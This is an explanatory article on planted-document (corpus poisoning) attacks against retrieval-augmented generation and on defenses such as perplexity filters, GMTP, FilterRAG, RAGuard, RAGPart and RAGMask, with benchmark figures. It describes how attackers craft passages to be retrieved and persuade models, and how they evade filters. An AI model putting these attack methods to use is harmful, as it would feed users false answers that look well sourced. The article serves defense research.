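# Defenses against planted documents in retrieval-augmented generation: blocking retrieval or blocking persuasion

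## How a planted document changes an answer, and where a defense can stop it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a document collection, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Developers use RAG because a model on its own can draw only on its training data, which ends at some date, and tends to produce false statements about things that data doesn't cover. Search products such as Microsoft's Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity use RAG, as do many company assistants that answer from internal files.

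Retrieval-augmented generation takes part of a system's knowledge from a document collection that other people can often write to. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia page or put up a website, and an employee can add a file to the company's store. If the system retrieves a false document and the model repeats its claim, the user gets a wrong answer that looks well sourced. Defenses try either to keep the false document from reaching the model or to keep the model from adopting its claim.

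### From question to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the study that framed the problem for most later work, used the test question "Who wrote the theme song for Mission: Impossible?" The right answer is Lalo Schifrin, and the study used John Williams as the false one.

The system starts with a corpus, a document collection cut into passages. The corpus for Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, holds 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. Before any question arrives, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding too. The retriever then scores each passage by its similarity to the question, usually using the dot product of the two embeddings (multiply matching entries and add the results) or the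 cosine of the angle between them. It returns the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k. Zou and colleagues use a k of 5 in their standard set-up.

Software then pastes those five passages into a prompt with the question and an instruction. Zou and colleagues told the model to give a short answer based on the passages, or to say "I don't know" if it could not find one there. For the theme song, the passages might cover the television series and its music, and the model would find Schifrin's name in them.

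No step in this chain checks whether a passage is true. The retriever measures how close a passage is in meaning to the question, and the model is instructed to use whatever passages it receives as its source.

### The attacker's aim and the two conditions

Zou and colleagues wrote the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks M target questions Q₁ … Q_M, chooses a target answer Rᵢ for each, and adds N planted passages per question to the corpus D. Call the set of all planted passages Γ. The attacker wants the Γ that maximises

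(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

Here E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the top-k set the retriever returns from the enlarged corpus, LLM(…) is the model's answer, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the share of target questions that get the target answer.

Planted passages enter this expression only through the top-k set. A passage outside that set never reaches the model, so it cannot change the answer. The retrieval condition is therefore that a planted passage must be among the top k for the target question. At k = 5, a single planted passage only has to outscore the fifth-best honest one.

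For the sum to grow, the model must also give the target answer Rᵢ after reading the planted passage. This requirement is called the generation condition, or persuasion. Zou and colleagues used a stricter version, in which the model must give the target answer when the planted passage is the only one it reads. They reasoned that the model would then probably give the same answer when it read other passages too.

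An attack could in principle succeed without meeting that stricter version. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) built planted passages meant to work only alongside an honest passage. Seven of 311 attempts worked that way on Llama-3-8B, and none did on the larger Llama-3.1-70B. They also reran the ordinary PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions with five planted passages per question. In 91 of the 92 successful cases, a single planted passage was enough to reproduce the target answer. So the stricter version fits the attacks that work in practice.

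Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, so a passage that only repeats it will rank near the top, but it contains no claim for the model to adopt. A persuasive passage for John Williams may differ too much from the question's wording to reach the top five. Zou and colleagues tested both extremes. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the five planted passages that reached the top five, and the second is the share of target questions that got the target answer.

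| Planted passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only repeat the question | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| Only argue for the false answer | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| Built for both conditions (black-box) | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, is the exception. There, the attacker's persuasive text was already close enough to the question to be retrieved without extra help. A defense that looks for signs of that help would find nothing.

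*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) requires only one of the two conditions, counting a poisoning attack as successful once the retriever returns a planted passage. By that definition, the attack in the top row of the table succeeded completely, though it changed almost no answers. Requiring both conditions is more useful for judging defenses, and recent work such as *ShieldRAG* (2026) still does so.

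### What the original attack assumed and achieved

In Zou and colleagues' tests, the attacker could add a few passages to the corpus but could not read the corpus, query the language model or see the model's parameters. In the black-box setting, the attacker also could not query the retriever or see its parameters. In the white-box setting, the attacker had the retriever's parameters and could compute the score a passage would get. Zou and colleagues justified the white-box setting by noting that many systems use publicly available retrievers and by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Others use "black-box" differently. Arzanipour and colleagues let a black-box attacker send queries and see the answers.

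Both settings give the attacker a large advantage by assuming they know the target question. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that a realistic attacker would more often push one claim across many questions that nobody can list in advance. They found almost no defenses designed for that case.

In 2024, the black-box attack planted five passages per question among the 2.68 million clean texts of Natural Questions and succeeded on 97% of 100 target questions. Without the attack, the same system, which used Google's PaLM 2, answered 70% of those questions correctly. Across the eight language models tested, the attack's success rate on this benchmark ranged from 88% to 97%. White-box knowledge raised the share of planted passages retrieved from 96% to 100% but did not change the 97% success rate. The attack was also hard to notice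 from outside, since in a check on 1,000 other questions, black-box planted passages were retrieved for 0.3% of them and changed no answers.

Those models are now outdated, but newer ones have the same weakness. In Dahal and Xiong's rerun with Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 92 times in 100 with five planted passages and 64 times in 100 with one. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used the original planted passages with a different retriever and different language models, and measured a 79% success rate. Dahal and Xiong's models all date from 2024, so their figures are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond.

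In the original study, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five passages given to the model were planted. The attack's success rate on Natural Questions was 48% with one planted passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Removing some of the planted passages therefore helps, but a filter that catches four out of five still leaves the attacker with a roughly even chance of success.

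### How to measure a defense

Attack success rate, the quantity in the formula above, is the share of target questions for which the system gives the target answer. Researchers usually compute it by checking whether the target answer appears anywhere in the model's reply. This is quick and mostly adequate when the model answers in a few words. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues got 97% this way and 92% by reading the replies themselves. But the method also counts replies that mention the false answer to reject or question it. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, Dahal and Xiong counted 60 successes in 100 by matching text. When they used a second language model to judge whether each reply endorsed the false answer, the count was 35, with 9 more uncertain.

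Accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly, either on a clean corpus or under attack. Accuracy under attack and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because a model can also give a different wrong answer or decline to answer. An attack success rate therefore means little without the accuracy beside it. A system that always replied "I don't know" would be useless, yet its attack success rate would be zero.

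Filters are also measured by their miss rate, the share of planted passages they let through, and their false-positive rate, the share of honest passages they remove. Lowering the threshold for suspicion reduces misses but removes more honest passages. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a filter that checks five honest passages per question removes one every two questions on average, and sometimes that passage contains the answer. Some detectors judge the whole fetched set at once and block the answer if the set looks wrong. For those, both rates are shares of questions instead of passages.

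A detector's miss rate applies only to the attack it was measured on. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that use the distribution of retrieval scores, each set to a false-positive rate of 1%. On HotpotQA, each detector intercepted 59 of 60 successful attacks that planted one passage per question, but at the same threshold intercepted none of the 96 that planted five.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a suspicion score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means planted passages tend to score lower than honest ones. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, a score with a good AUROC can still miss many planted passages at the low false-positive rate an operator would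 want.

Certified accuracy differs in that it is proved for all possible attacks within a limit. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets that limit as a corruption budget k', the number of top-k passages the attacker may control. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer is guaranteed to stay correct, whatever those passages contain and wherever they rank. A certified accuracy of 80% at k' = 1 means that for 80 questions in 100, no single planted passage can make the answer wrong. The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker gets a second passage into the top-k.

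### Attackers who know the defense

An adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and designs the attack against it. Testing with one matters because a system's robustness is its performance under the worst attack an attacker could mount. The system will do at least as well against any other attack, so any error in a test with old attacks overstates its robustness, by an unknown amount. Xiang and colleagues call relying on such tests a common pitfall in AI security.

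Mohanty and colleagues showed how large the overstatement can be by testing their own defense. Its first layer screened documents as they entered the corpus, the second reordered the fetched passages by trust, and the third put the question to three language models and compared their answers. On Natural Questions, the defense cut the attack success of the original PoisonedRAG passages from 79% to 1%. They then simulated an attacker who knew that the first layer relied heavily on a surface feature common to the original passages. Without that feature, all 500 planted documents passed the screen. Attack success was 62% with the full defense and 56% with no defense.

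This attacker ran no optimisation and never touched the retriever. Most of the protection had depended on a pattern in the earlier attack, and the two later layers did not make up for losing it because both used the same poisoned set of passages. Against an undefended system, the altered passages succeeded less often than the originals (56% against 79%). Forcing attackers to accept that lower success rate helps a defender, but far less than the drop to 1% suggested.

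Defenses in neighbouring fields have also failed when attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers adapted their attacks to 12 well-known defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in a model's input) and broke all of them fully or substantially. Those defenses guard against different attacks, so the result is only a warning for RAG. Xu and colleagues found that few RAG defenses have been tested against an attacker who knew of them, and they call the figures from other tests "systematically optimistic". Surviving an adaptive attack is much better evidence for a defense than surviving an attack published before it, but it isn't proof, because a better adaptive attack may exist.

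### Where the defenses sit

A defender can step in at several points between the corpus and the answer. When a document enters the corpus, a system can check its origin. The defender can also change the retriever so that planted passages score lower. After retrieval, filters and rerankers can drop or demote passages before the model reads them, so an attack that met the retrieval condition can still fail. During generation, a system can target persuasion by limiting how much any one passage affects the answer, for example by answering from separate passages and combining the results. After a wrong answer is discovered, a defender can use traceback methods to look for the passage responsible.

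Surveys disagree about which defense belongs at which stage. Some filters compare the retrieved passages with one another. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, classify these filters as generation-stage defenses because they protect the generator, while Xu and colleagues place several of the same methods at retrieval. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that many practical defenses span stages.

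Filters that act between retrieval and generation are better grouped by the signal they use than by their position, because an adaptive attacker has to falsify that signal. Some filters check the text of each passage for odd wording or excessive similarity to the question. Others compare passages with one another. *GuardRAG* (2026), for example, analyses the structure of the retrieved group and needs no extra calls to a language model. A third group checks for conflicts between sources, or between a passage and the model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training and can recall unaided). The last group measures how much each passage influences the answer.

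## Filtering passages by how their text reads

The simplest filters check each passage's wording, sometimes together with the question. They take little compute and don't need to know the right answer. But they work only if planted passages read differently from genuine ones, and an attacker can try to write passages that don't.

### Perplexity and its threshold

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to each token, based on everything before it. For a passage of n tokens w₁ … wₙ,

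PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

If a model assigns four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16, the product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last token's probability were 1 in 10,000 instead, the perplexity would rise to 20. In a 100-token passage, with the other probabilities unchanged, the same swap would raise the perplexity by only about 7%, because the formula averages over the whole passage.

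A defender can compute the perplexity of each retrieved passage with a small model, usually GPT-2 from 2019, and drop every passage above a threshold. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, set the threshold at 200 because machine-optimised gibberish had scored above 1,000 in earlier work. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, set it at the 99th percentile of a sample of honest passages, which fixes the expected loss of honest passages in advance at about 1%. Lowering the threshold to the 80th percentile would catch more planted passages but would also remove one honest passage in five. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, lost a similar share when they ran a perplexity filter on Natural Questions with no planted passages in the corpus. It removed 19.7% of the honest passages,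 or about one of the five retrieved for each question at k = 5.

Perplexity filters work well against passages optimised token by token. An attacker with the retriever's parameters can search for tokens that raise a passage's similarity to the question, usually with HotFlip, a method from 2018. Because the search rates tokens only by their effect on similarity, it tends to produce a run of unrelated words, to which a language model assigns very low probabilities. Kim and colleagues' filter removed at least 99.6% of these passages on three benchmarks.

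When a language model writes fluent text, it mostly picks tokens with a high probability, and a second model will usually give those tokens a high probability too. Because these probabilities don't measure truth, a paragraph that wrongly credits John Williams with the Mission: Impossible theme can be just as predictable as one that correctly credits Lalo Schifrin.

### Early tests of simple filters

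Zou and colleagues tested perplexity filtering against their own attack and found no threshold that caught most planted texts without also flagging a large share of clean ones. They suspected that this was because GPT-4 had written the persuasive part of each passage and the rest, in the black-box setting, was an ordinary question. White-box passages were slightly easier to detect. They say they computed the perplexity scores with cl100k_base, but that is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives no probabilities, so it is unclear what produced the scores. Their conclusion still holds, because Kumar and Sahaym, using GPT-2 and a threshold meant to wrongly flag 1% of clean passages, missed every one of the original planted passages for Natural Questions.

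Zou and colleagues also tried removing duplicates, in case an attacker planted the same text five times for a question. They computed a hash of every text (a short code that is the same for identical texts) and deleted repeats. Attack success did not change on any of the three benchmarks, staying at 91% or higher in the black-box setting. GPT-4 had written each planted passage separately, so no two were identical. An attacker can therefore evade this filter by having a language model write five versions of a passage.

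Another filter that takes little compute, the embedding-norm filter, uses a passage's embedding instead of its words. It removes passages whose embeddings have an unusually large norm, or length. The dot product of a question embedding q and a passage embedding d equals ‖q‖ · ‖d‖ · cos θ, where ‖d‖ is the norm of the passage's embedding and θ is the angle between the two. A passage can therefore score higher because its embedding points closer to the question's direction or just because its embedding is longer.

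Kim and colleagues tested this filter with two widely used retrievers. With Contriever, it removed every planted PoisonedRAG passage from the top ten, but it also lowered retrieval quality on clean HotpotQA from 0.604 to 0.383 on nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant passages near the top. With DPR, which encodes questions and passages with separate networks, it removed less than 2% of the planted passages. The filter assumes that planted passages rank highly because their embeddings are long, which evidently wasn't true with DPR. It can't work in systems that scale all embeddings to the same length.

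### Attacks written to be readable

Attackers responded to perplexity filters by making readability part of the attack's objective. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) give the main example in *Adversarial Decoding*, a method for producing text that satisfies the retriever and that a language model still rates as readable. They tested it against an ordinary perplexity filter and a filter that asked GPT-4o to rate each passage's readability from 0 to 5. They set both filters to catch 80% of the planted passages and counted how many honest ones were also caught.

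| Planted passages | Honest passages lost: perplexity filter | Honest passages lost: readability filter |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, an earlier fluent attack | 13.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial Decoding | 16.7% | 63.3% |

The readability filter blocked the older attack completely but did nothing against the newer one, Adversarial Decoding. The perplexity filter worked better against Adversarial Decoding, but it also removed one in six legitimate passages.

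Later attacks made perplexity even less useful for filtering. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that perplexity easily separated HotFlip text from honest top-ranked documents but was poor at separating text produced by the paper's own attack. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defenses, reported the same result. Its perplexity filter detected gradient-based attacks but failed on readable ones. Two attacks from 2026 optimize for fluency directly. *Confundo* rewards low perplexity, and *SilentRetrieval* keeps each passage's perplexity under a limit set from honest documents.

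The attack in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tries to make the system give vague non-answers instead of a chosen false answer, but its planted passages still have to get past the filter. Perplexity separated them from legitimate passages with an AUROC of 0.548 on Natural Questions, barely above chance, and 0.760 on HotpotQA. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the AUROC was 0.197 because the planted passages were more fluent than the legitimate ones. Reversing the rule to remove the most fluent text would help on FiQA, but on HotpotQA it would tend to remove legitimate passages first.

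Some attacks become much less effective when their passages must be readable. Kim and colleagues compared Adversarial Decoding with Phantom, an attack that uses HotFlip without regard to fluency. Both targeted any question containing a trigger word. With no defense, on Natural Questions with Contriever, Phantom got 964 of a possible 1,000 planted passages into the top ten over 200 questions, with an attack success rate of 99.5%. Adversarial Decoding got 203 into the top ten, with a success rate of 44%. A perplexity filter can therefore help if it pushes this kind of attacker towards the weaker method. It doesn't help in this way against the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, which targets one known question and already uses fluent text.

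### RAGuard (Cheng et al.)

Cheng and colleagues tried to make perplexity more sensitive by comparing parts of a passage. (RAGuard-ZKIP, a defense that examines the model's outputs, is unrelated.) RAGuard (Cheng et al.) first retrieves three times as many passages as the model will read, 15 instead of 5, so that honest replacements are available. It then splits each passage R into two halves and computes f for each half, the average negative log-probability of its tokens. The paper calls f perplexity, but it is the logarithm of the perplexity defined above. Three scores follow:

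- PD(R) = f(first half) − f(second half)
- PM(R) = the larger of the two values of f
- TS(R) = the similarity between the embeddings of the question and the passage

The first score, PD, targets passages assembled from unlike parts. If the two halves of a passage have perplexities of 60 and 20, PD is log 3, or about 1.1. The second score targets passages whose halves are equally garbled, which would have a PD near zero. The third targets passages that match the question suspiciously well.

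The defender sets the thresholds by drawing 1,000 random passages from the corpus and computing the same scores for them. RAGuard (Cheng et al.) removes a retrieved passage if its PD falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of that sample, or if its PM or TS falls in the highest 2.5%. The model then reads the five highest-ranked passages that remain.

The rule for TS cannot work as written. The top 2.5% of a random sample from Natural Questions corresponds to about 67,000 of the corpus's 2.68 million passages, and the 15 passages retrieved for a question will nearly always be among them, planted or not. A usable threshold has to come from genuine passages that were retrieved, which is how Kumar and Sahaym set it when they rebuilt the filter.

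Cheng and colleagues tested the white-box PoisonedRAG attack. Each cell shows the miss rate followed by the false-positive rate.

| Filter | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 40.7% / 69.7% | 41.6% / 39.6% | 58.7% / 70.4% |
| Perplexity of shorter stretches | 29.2% / 20.4% | 28.5% / 19.7% | 27.4% / 19.3% |
| RAGuard (Cheng et al.) | 3.8% / 2.8% | 7.6% / 3.9% | 5.9% / 9.9% |

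In Kim and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter removed nearly all white-box PoisonedRAG passages, which seems to conflict with the top row. The results probably differ because the two teams tested different text under the same name. Kim and colleagues' planted passages contained an obvious run of unrelated words, while Zou and colleagues reported that optimisation had only slightly affected the quality of theirs.

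The low false-positive rates in the bottom row are doubtful. Cheng and colleagues report that a version with only the PD and TS rules removed 40% of honest passages on Natural Questions. The full filter adds a third rule, which can only remove more passages, so 2.8% and 40% can't both be right. The 9.8% average that Kumar and Sahaym measured over four corpora is a safer figure for planning. It is close to the 10% one would expect from four cut-offs of 2.5% each.

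Cheng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the system's accuracy. The proof assumes that planted passages are no more common among the retrieved passages than in the whole corpus. The bound therefore doesn't cover targeted attacks, which it was meant to address. In such an attack, 500 planted passages can make up only 0.02% of a corpus of 2.68 million and still fill the entire top five.

For an adaptive test, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the planted passages, and separately had people rewrite them to look like clean text. The filter missed 4.8% to 6.7% of the paraphrases on the three benchmarks above, but only 0.8% to 2.3% of the human-written versions. It is strange that the human-written passages were the easiest to catch, since good prose should rarely trigger the two perplexity rules. The similarity rule probably does not explain this, because on its own it missed 30.5%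 of the original planted passages on Natural Questions and 79.8% on MS-MARCO. Cheng and colleagues report only totals, so the cause is unknown.

Neither rewrite was tuned against the filter's scores, so these tests measure only resistance to a change of style. An adaptive attacker could attempt more. Kumar and Sahaym raised the miss rate from 19% to 76% just by removing a copied question from the planted passages. This broke the assumption that a planted passage must match the question unusually well, since it only needs to rank in the top five.

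### GMTP

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a passage, so a few odd ones hardly change it when the passage is long. Kim and colleagues' own defense, Gradient-based Masked Token Probability (GMTP), instead examines only the tokens that got the passage retrieved.

1. For each token t in passage d, the filter computes gₜ = ‖∇ₑₜ Sim(E_Q(q), E_D(d))‖₂. Here E_Q and E_D are the encoders for the question q and the passage, and eₜ is the vector that represents the token inside the encoder. The value gₜ measures how strongly a small change to that token would change the similarity score.
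2. It keeps the tokens with above-average gₜ, up to the ten highest.
3. It hides each of these in turn and has BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, compute the probability of the original token from the words on both sides.
4. It averages the five lowest probabilities. This average is the passage's P-score.
5. It removes the passage if the P-score is below a threshold τ, set at one tenth of the average P-score of 1,000 known relevant passages.

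On Natural Questions with DPR, that average was 0.225, so τ was about 0.02. Genuine passages that contained the answer had a mean P-score of 0.29, while planted passages averaged 0.0002, so the exact threshold matters little.

GMTP removed between 98.7% and 100% of the PoisonedRAG passages that had reached the top ten, with a false-positive rate of about 5%. On Natural Questions with DPR, attack success fell from 80% to 3.5%, while accuracy on a clean corpus fell from 59.5% to 56.5%. The accuracy loss was larger on MS-MARCO with Contriever, from 71% to 59.5%.

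Those are good results, but a plain perplexity filter removed just as many of the same passages, and with Contriever it did less damage to retrieval. GMTP's main advantage was against Adversarial Decoding. With DPR, the perplexity filter removed 55% of those passages on Natural Questions, 62% on HotpotQA and 21% on MS-MARCO, while GMTP removed all of them on all three datasets. Text that is readable overall can still contain a few words added only to get it retrieved, and those words were hard to predict from their surroundings.

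Adversarial Decoding predates GMTP, though, so its passages weren't built to score well on masked-token probability, and this wasn't an adaptive test. Kim and colleagues came closest to one when they reduced the number of optimised tokens in the PoisonedRAG passages. With a single such token, only 282 of 1,000 planted passages reached the top ten on Natural Questions, and GMTP removed half of those, leaving about 140.

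Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may struggle with false text that nobody optimised, which they did not test. They add that an attacker who skips the optimisation cannot be sure of retrieval. This is generally true, but the black-box PoisonedRAG results weaken the point considerably, because those passages took nearly all of the top-five places on Natural Questions without any token-level search. GMTP is based on the assumption that a passage needs unnatural words to be retrieved, which is often false when the attacker knows the question.

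GMTP needs the retriever's gradients, so a company that gets its embeddings from an outside provider, without access to the model, could not run it.

### FilterRAG

FilterRAG, presented by Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looks for text that is too closely on topic rather than assuming that planted text is badly written. An attacker wants the passage to match the question and promote one answer, so words from both should appear in it unusually often.

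The filter first gives a small language model the question q and a single retrieved passage d, and gets an answer a. It then computes

Freq-Density = ( Σ Freq(w, d) ) / UniqueWords(d)

where the sum runs over the words w in d that match a word in the question or in the answer, Freq(w, d) is how often w occurs in the passage, and UniqueWords(d) is the number of different words in it. Words match if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.6, so near-synonyms count. Suppose a passage has 50 different words, and words matching the question or answer occur 15 times. Its density is 0.3, and at the default threshold of 0.2 FilterRAG removes it. An honest passage with 80 different words and 8 matches has a density of 0.1 and stays.

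With GPT-4 writing the answers, FilterRAG cut the attack success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 87% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 90% to 9% on HotpotQA. Accuracy stayed within four points of a clean system's. Perplexity filters miss fluent passages like these, so using a different signal helped.

However, the test favored the filter. Edemacu and colleagues deliberately retrieved two planted and two honest passages per question, and the model read two, so a perfect filter would always have left enough honest text. In the original attack, planted passages could take all five places.

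The filter also depends on a well-chosen threshold. On MS-MARCO, accuracy was 84% at a threshold of 0.2 but fell to 62% at 0.1, because the filter removed honest passages that discussed the question directly. Planted passages made up 23% of what the model read at 0.3 and 54% at 0.4. This filter lacks GMTP's wide gap between honest and planted scores. Edemacu and colleagues also offer a second version, ML-FilterRAG, which replaces the hand-set threshold with a small classifier trained on Freq-Density, perplexity and two other features. It did slightly better on most measures, but it was trained on labelled examples of planted passages from the same type of attack as the test.

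Edemacu and colleagues tested only the PoisonedRAG attack, and no attacker who knew about the filter. When they counted only identical words as matches, the share of planted passages in the model's context on MS-MARCO rose from 6.5% to 41.5%, and attack success rose from 9% to 26%. They concluded that synonyms could defeat exact matching, which is why the default accepts near-synonyms. Loosening the match further, to a similarity of 0.4, removed every planted passage but lowered accuracy to 50%, because honest passages about the same subject were then just as dense with matching words. FilterRAG depends on planted passages being more repetitive than honest ones. PoisonedRAG's passages were, but neither of the attacker's two conditions requires repetition.

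## Making planted passages harder to retrieve

Text filters inspect passages after retrieval, while other defenses act earlier so that fewer planted passages reach the top-k. The defender can reword the question, compute similarity scores differently, retrain the retriever, or add honest passages that compete for the same places.

### Rewording the question

In question paraphrasing, a language model rewords the user's question and the retriever searches with the new wording. Zou and colleagues borrowed the idea from defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They paraphrased only the questions, because paraphrasing millions of passages would take too much computation. Their black-box planted passages contained the exact target question, so a reworded question might have matched them less well, but the attack still succeeded at a high rate.

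Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also found that paraphrasing had almost no effect. Their RAG Security Bench tests 13 attacks against 7 defenses. On Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of target questions with or without paraphrasing, while paraphrasing lowered the white-box version's success rate from 64% to 63%. Even without paraphrasing, both rates were well below the 97% reported in the original PoisonedRAG study, a gap Zhang and colleagues attribute to the choice of language models. When GPT-4.1 both wrote the planted passages and answered the questions, the black-box attack succeeded 84% of the time.

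Paraphrasing fails because it has to preserve the question's meaning, and the retriever matches on meaning. "Who composed the Mission: Impossible theme?" should bring up the same passages as the original question, including planted ones. *UniC-RAG* (2025), which presents an attack whose planted texts each target many questions, gives the same explanation for the attack's high success under paraphrasing. This defense becomes less effective as retrievers get better at handling different wordings.

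Paraphrasing questions also did little to keep planted texts from being retrieved when the questions were medical rather than encyclopedic. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024) tested three retrievers on a corpus of medical textbooks. After paraphrasing, planted texts still reached the top two results for 80% to 98% of questions from two medical question sets and 52% to 85% from a third, only slightly lower than with the exact questions.

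Rewording the question helps when an attack depends on a particular string. One attack in RAG Security Bench makes the system refuse any question that contains an optimised trigger phrase, and paraphrasing cut its success rate from 99% to 48%. Larger changes to the question can help too. In a simulated conversation, Zhang and colleagues had the system rewrite the user's last question using the earlier turns. Planted passages then took 65% of the top-five places instead of 96%, and black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 44%. They credit the rewriting, but the earlier turns may also have helped, because a model had generated them from the correct answer.

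Pathmanathan and colleagues tried paraphrasing the documents instead, using Llama 3.3 70B. This broke up text that an attacker had optimised token by token, but it failed against documents that simply contained the question and against fluent rewrites.

### RAGPart and RAGMask

Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two defenses against an attacker whose document would not normally match the question. A seller, for instance, might add text to a product page so that it comes up in unrelated searches. Most of the document's similarity to the question then comes from the added text, and both defenses limit how much that text can contribute.

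RAGPart changes how the system represents each document. In the main tests it works as follows:

1. It splits the document into five fragments and computes an embedding for each.
2. It takes every possible set of three fragments and averages their embeddings. There are ten such sets, so each document gets ten embeddings.
3. It runs ten searches, one over each group of embeddings, and gets ten lists of top documents.
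4. It returns the documents that appear on the most lists.

With dot-product scoring, an averaged embedding's score is the average of its fragments' scores. Suppose the attacker's text gives one fragment a score of 0.9, while the other four score 0.1. A set of three fragments scores about 0.37 if it includes the optimised fragment and 0.1 if it doesn't. A legitimate document whose fragments all score 0.5 scores 0.5 in every set, so it ranks above the planted document on all ten lists.

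A legitimate document keeps its retrieval score only if its fragments resemble the whole. Contriever's training encourages this resemblance because it treats a random excerpt and the full document as a matching pair. Pathmanathan and colleagues found similar behaviour in other retrievers.

The system has to embed each fragment separately and then average the embeddings. If it instead joins three fragments and embeds the combined text, the attacker's words can still dominate the result. On FiQA with Contriever, joining the fragments first returned planted documents for 76% of questions under a gradient-based attack, compared with 95% with no defense. RAGPart returned them for at most 1%.

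Pathmanathan and colleagues also work out how many fragments an attacker must control. They assume that a set becomes harmful only when it contains at least two of the attacker's fragments. For N fragments in sets of r, with n of them controlled by the attacker, the number of harmful sets is

C(N, r) − C(N − n, r) − n · C(N − n, r − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five fragments in sets of three, an attacker who controls two makes 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 of the ten sets harmful, which is a minority. With three fragments, the number rises to seven. The calculation doesn't guarantee safety even below that point. The two-fragment rule is an assumption, and a planted document can still be returned without winning most of the lists, because the system returns several documents.

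RAGMask leaves the stored embeddings alone and checks documents when a question arrives:

1. It retrieves more documents than the model will read.
2. It masks a short stretch of each document, such as ten tokens, and recomputes the similarity score. It repeats this for every stretch.
3. It discards a stretch if masking it lowers the score by at least a threshold δ.
4. It scores the remaining text again and returns the highest-ranked documents.

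Unlike GMTP, RAGMask discards influential text however natural it reads, which makes it useful against fluent insertions.

Pathmanathan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the retriever returns at least one planted document, regardless of how the model then answers. The table gives averages over their four retrievers. AdvRAGgen, their own attack, rewrites the planted document fluently.

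| Share of questions | No defense | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: planted document retrieved, question copied in | 71% | 1% | 6% |
| Natural Questions: planted document retrieved, AdvRAGgen | 80% | 5% | 7% |
| Natural Questions: relevant honest document retrieved, no attack | 74% | 49% | 61% |
| FiQA: planted document retrieved, AdvRAGgen | 90% | 9% | 6% |
| FiQA: relevant honest document retrieved, no attack | 59% | 39% | 44% |

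Both defenses kept out most planted documents, but they also made relevant documents much harder to retrieve. Pathmanathan and colleagues' own figures contradict their description of this loss as minimal. On both datasets, RAGPart failed on about a third of the questions for which the ordinary retriever had found a relevant document. With one retriever, ANCE, the share of Natural Questions queries for which a relevant document was retrieved fell from 55% to 18%.

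RAGMask loses less, and its threshold, δ, lets an operator choose between protection and usefulness. In a separate test on FiQA, the undefended system found a relevant document for 74% of questions and returned AdvRAGgen's planted documents for 95%. With ten-token masks and a δ of 0.01, these rates fell to 66% and 7%. They were 73% and 28% at a δ of 0.05, and 74% and 49% at 0.1. A strict threshold also removes some of the text that makes honest documents relevant, because that text can have a large effect on their scores too.

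The two defenses also use computing power at different times. RAGPart embeds its fragments in advance but must store and search ten embeddings per document, or nearly 27 million for Natural Questions. RAGMask doesn't need a larger index, but it runs the encoder many times while the user waits. For 20 retrieved documents of 200 tokens each, ten-token masks require 400 extra encoder runs per question. Encoders are much smaller than the models that write answers, and the runs can happen in parallel.

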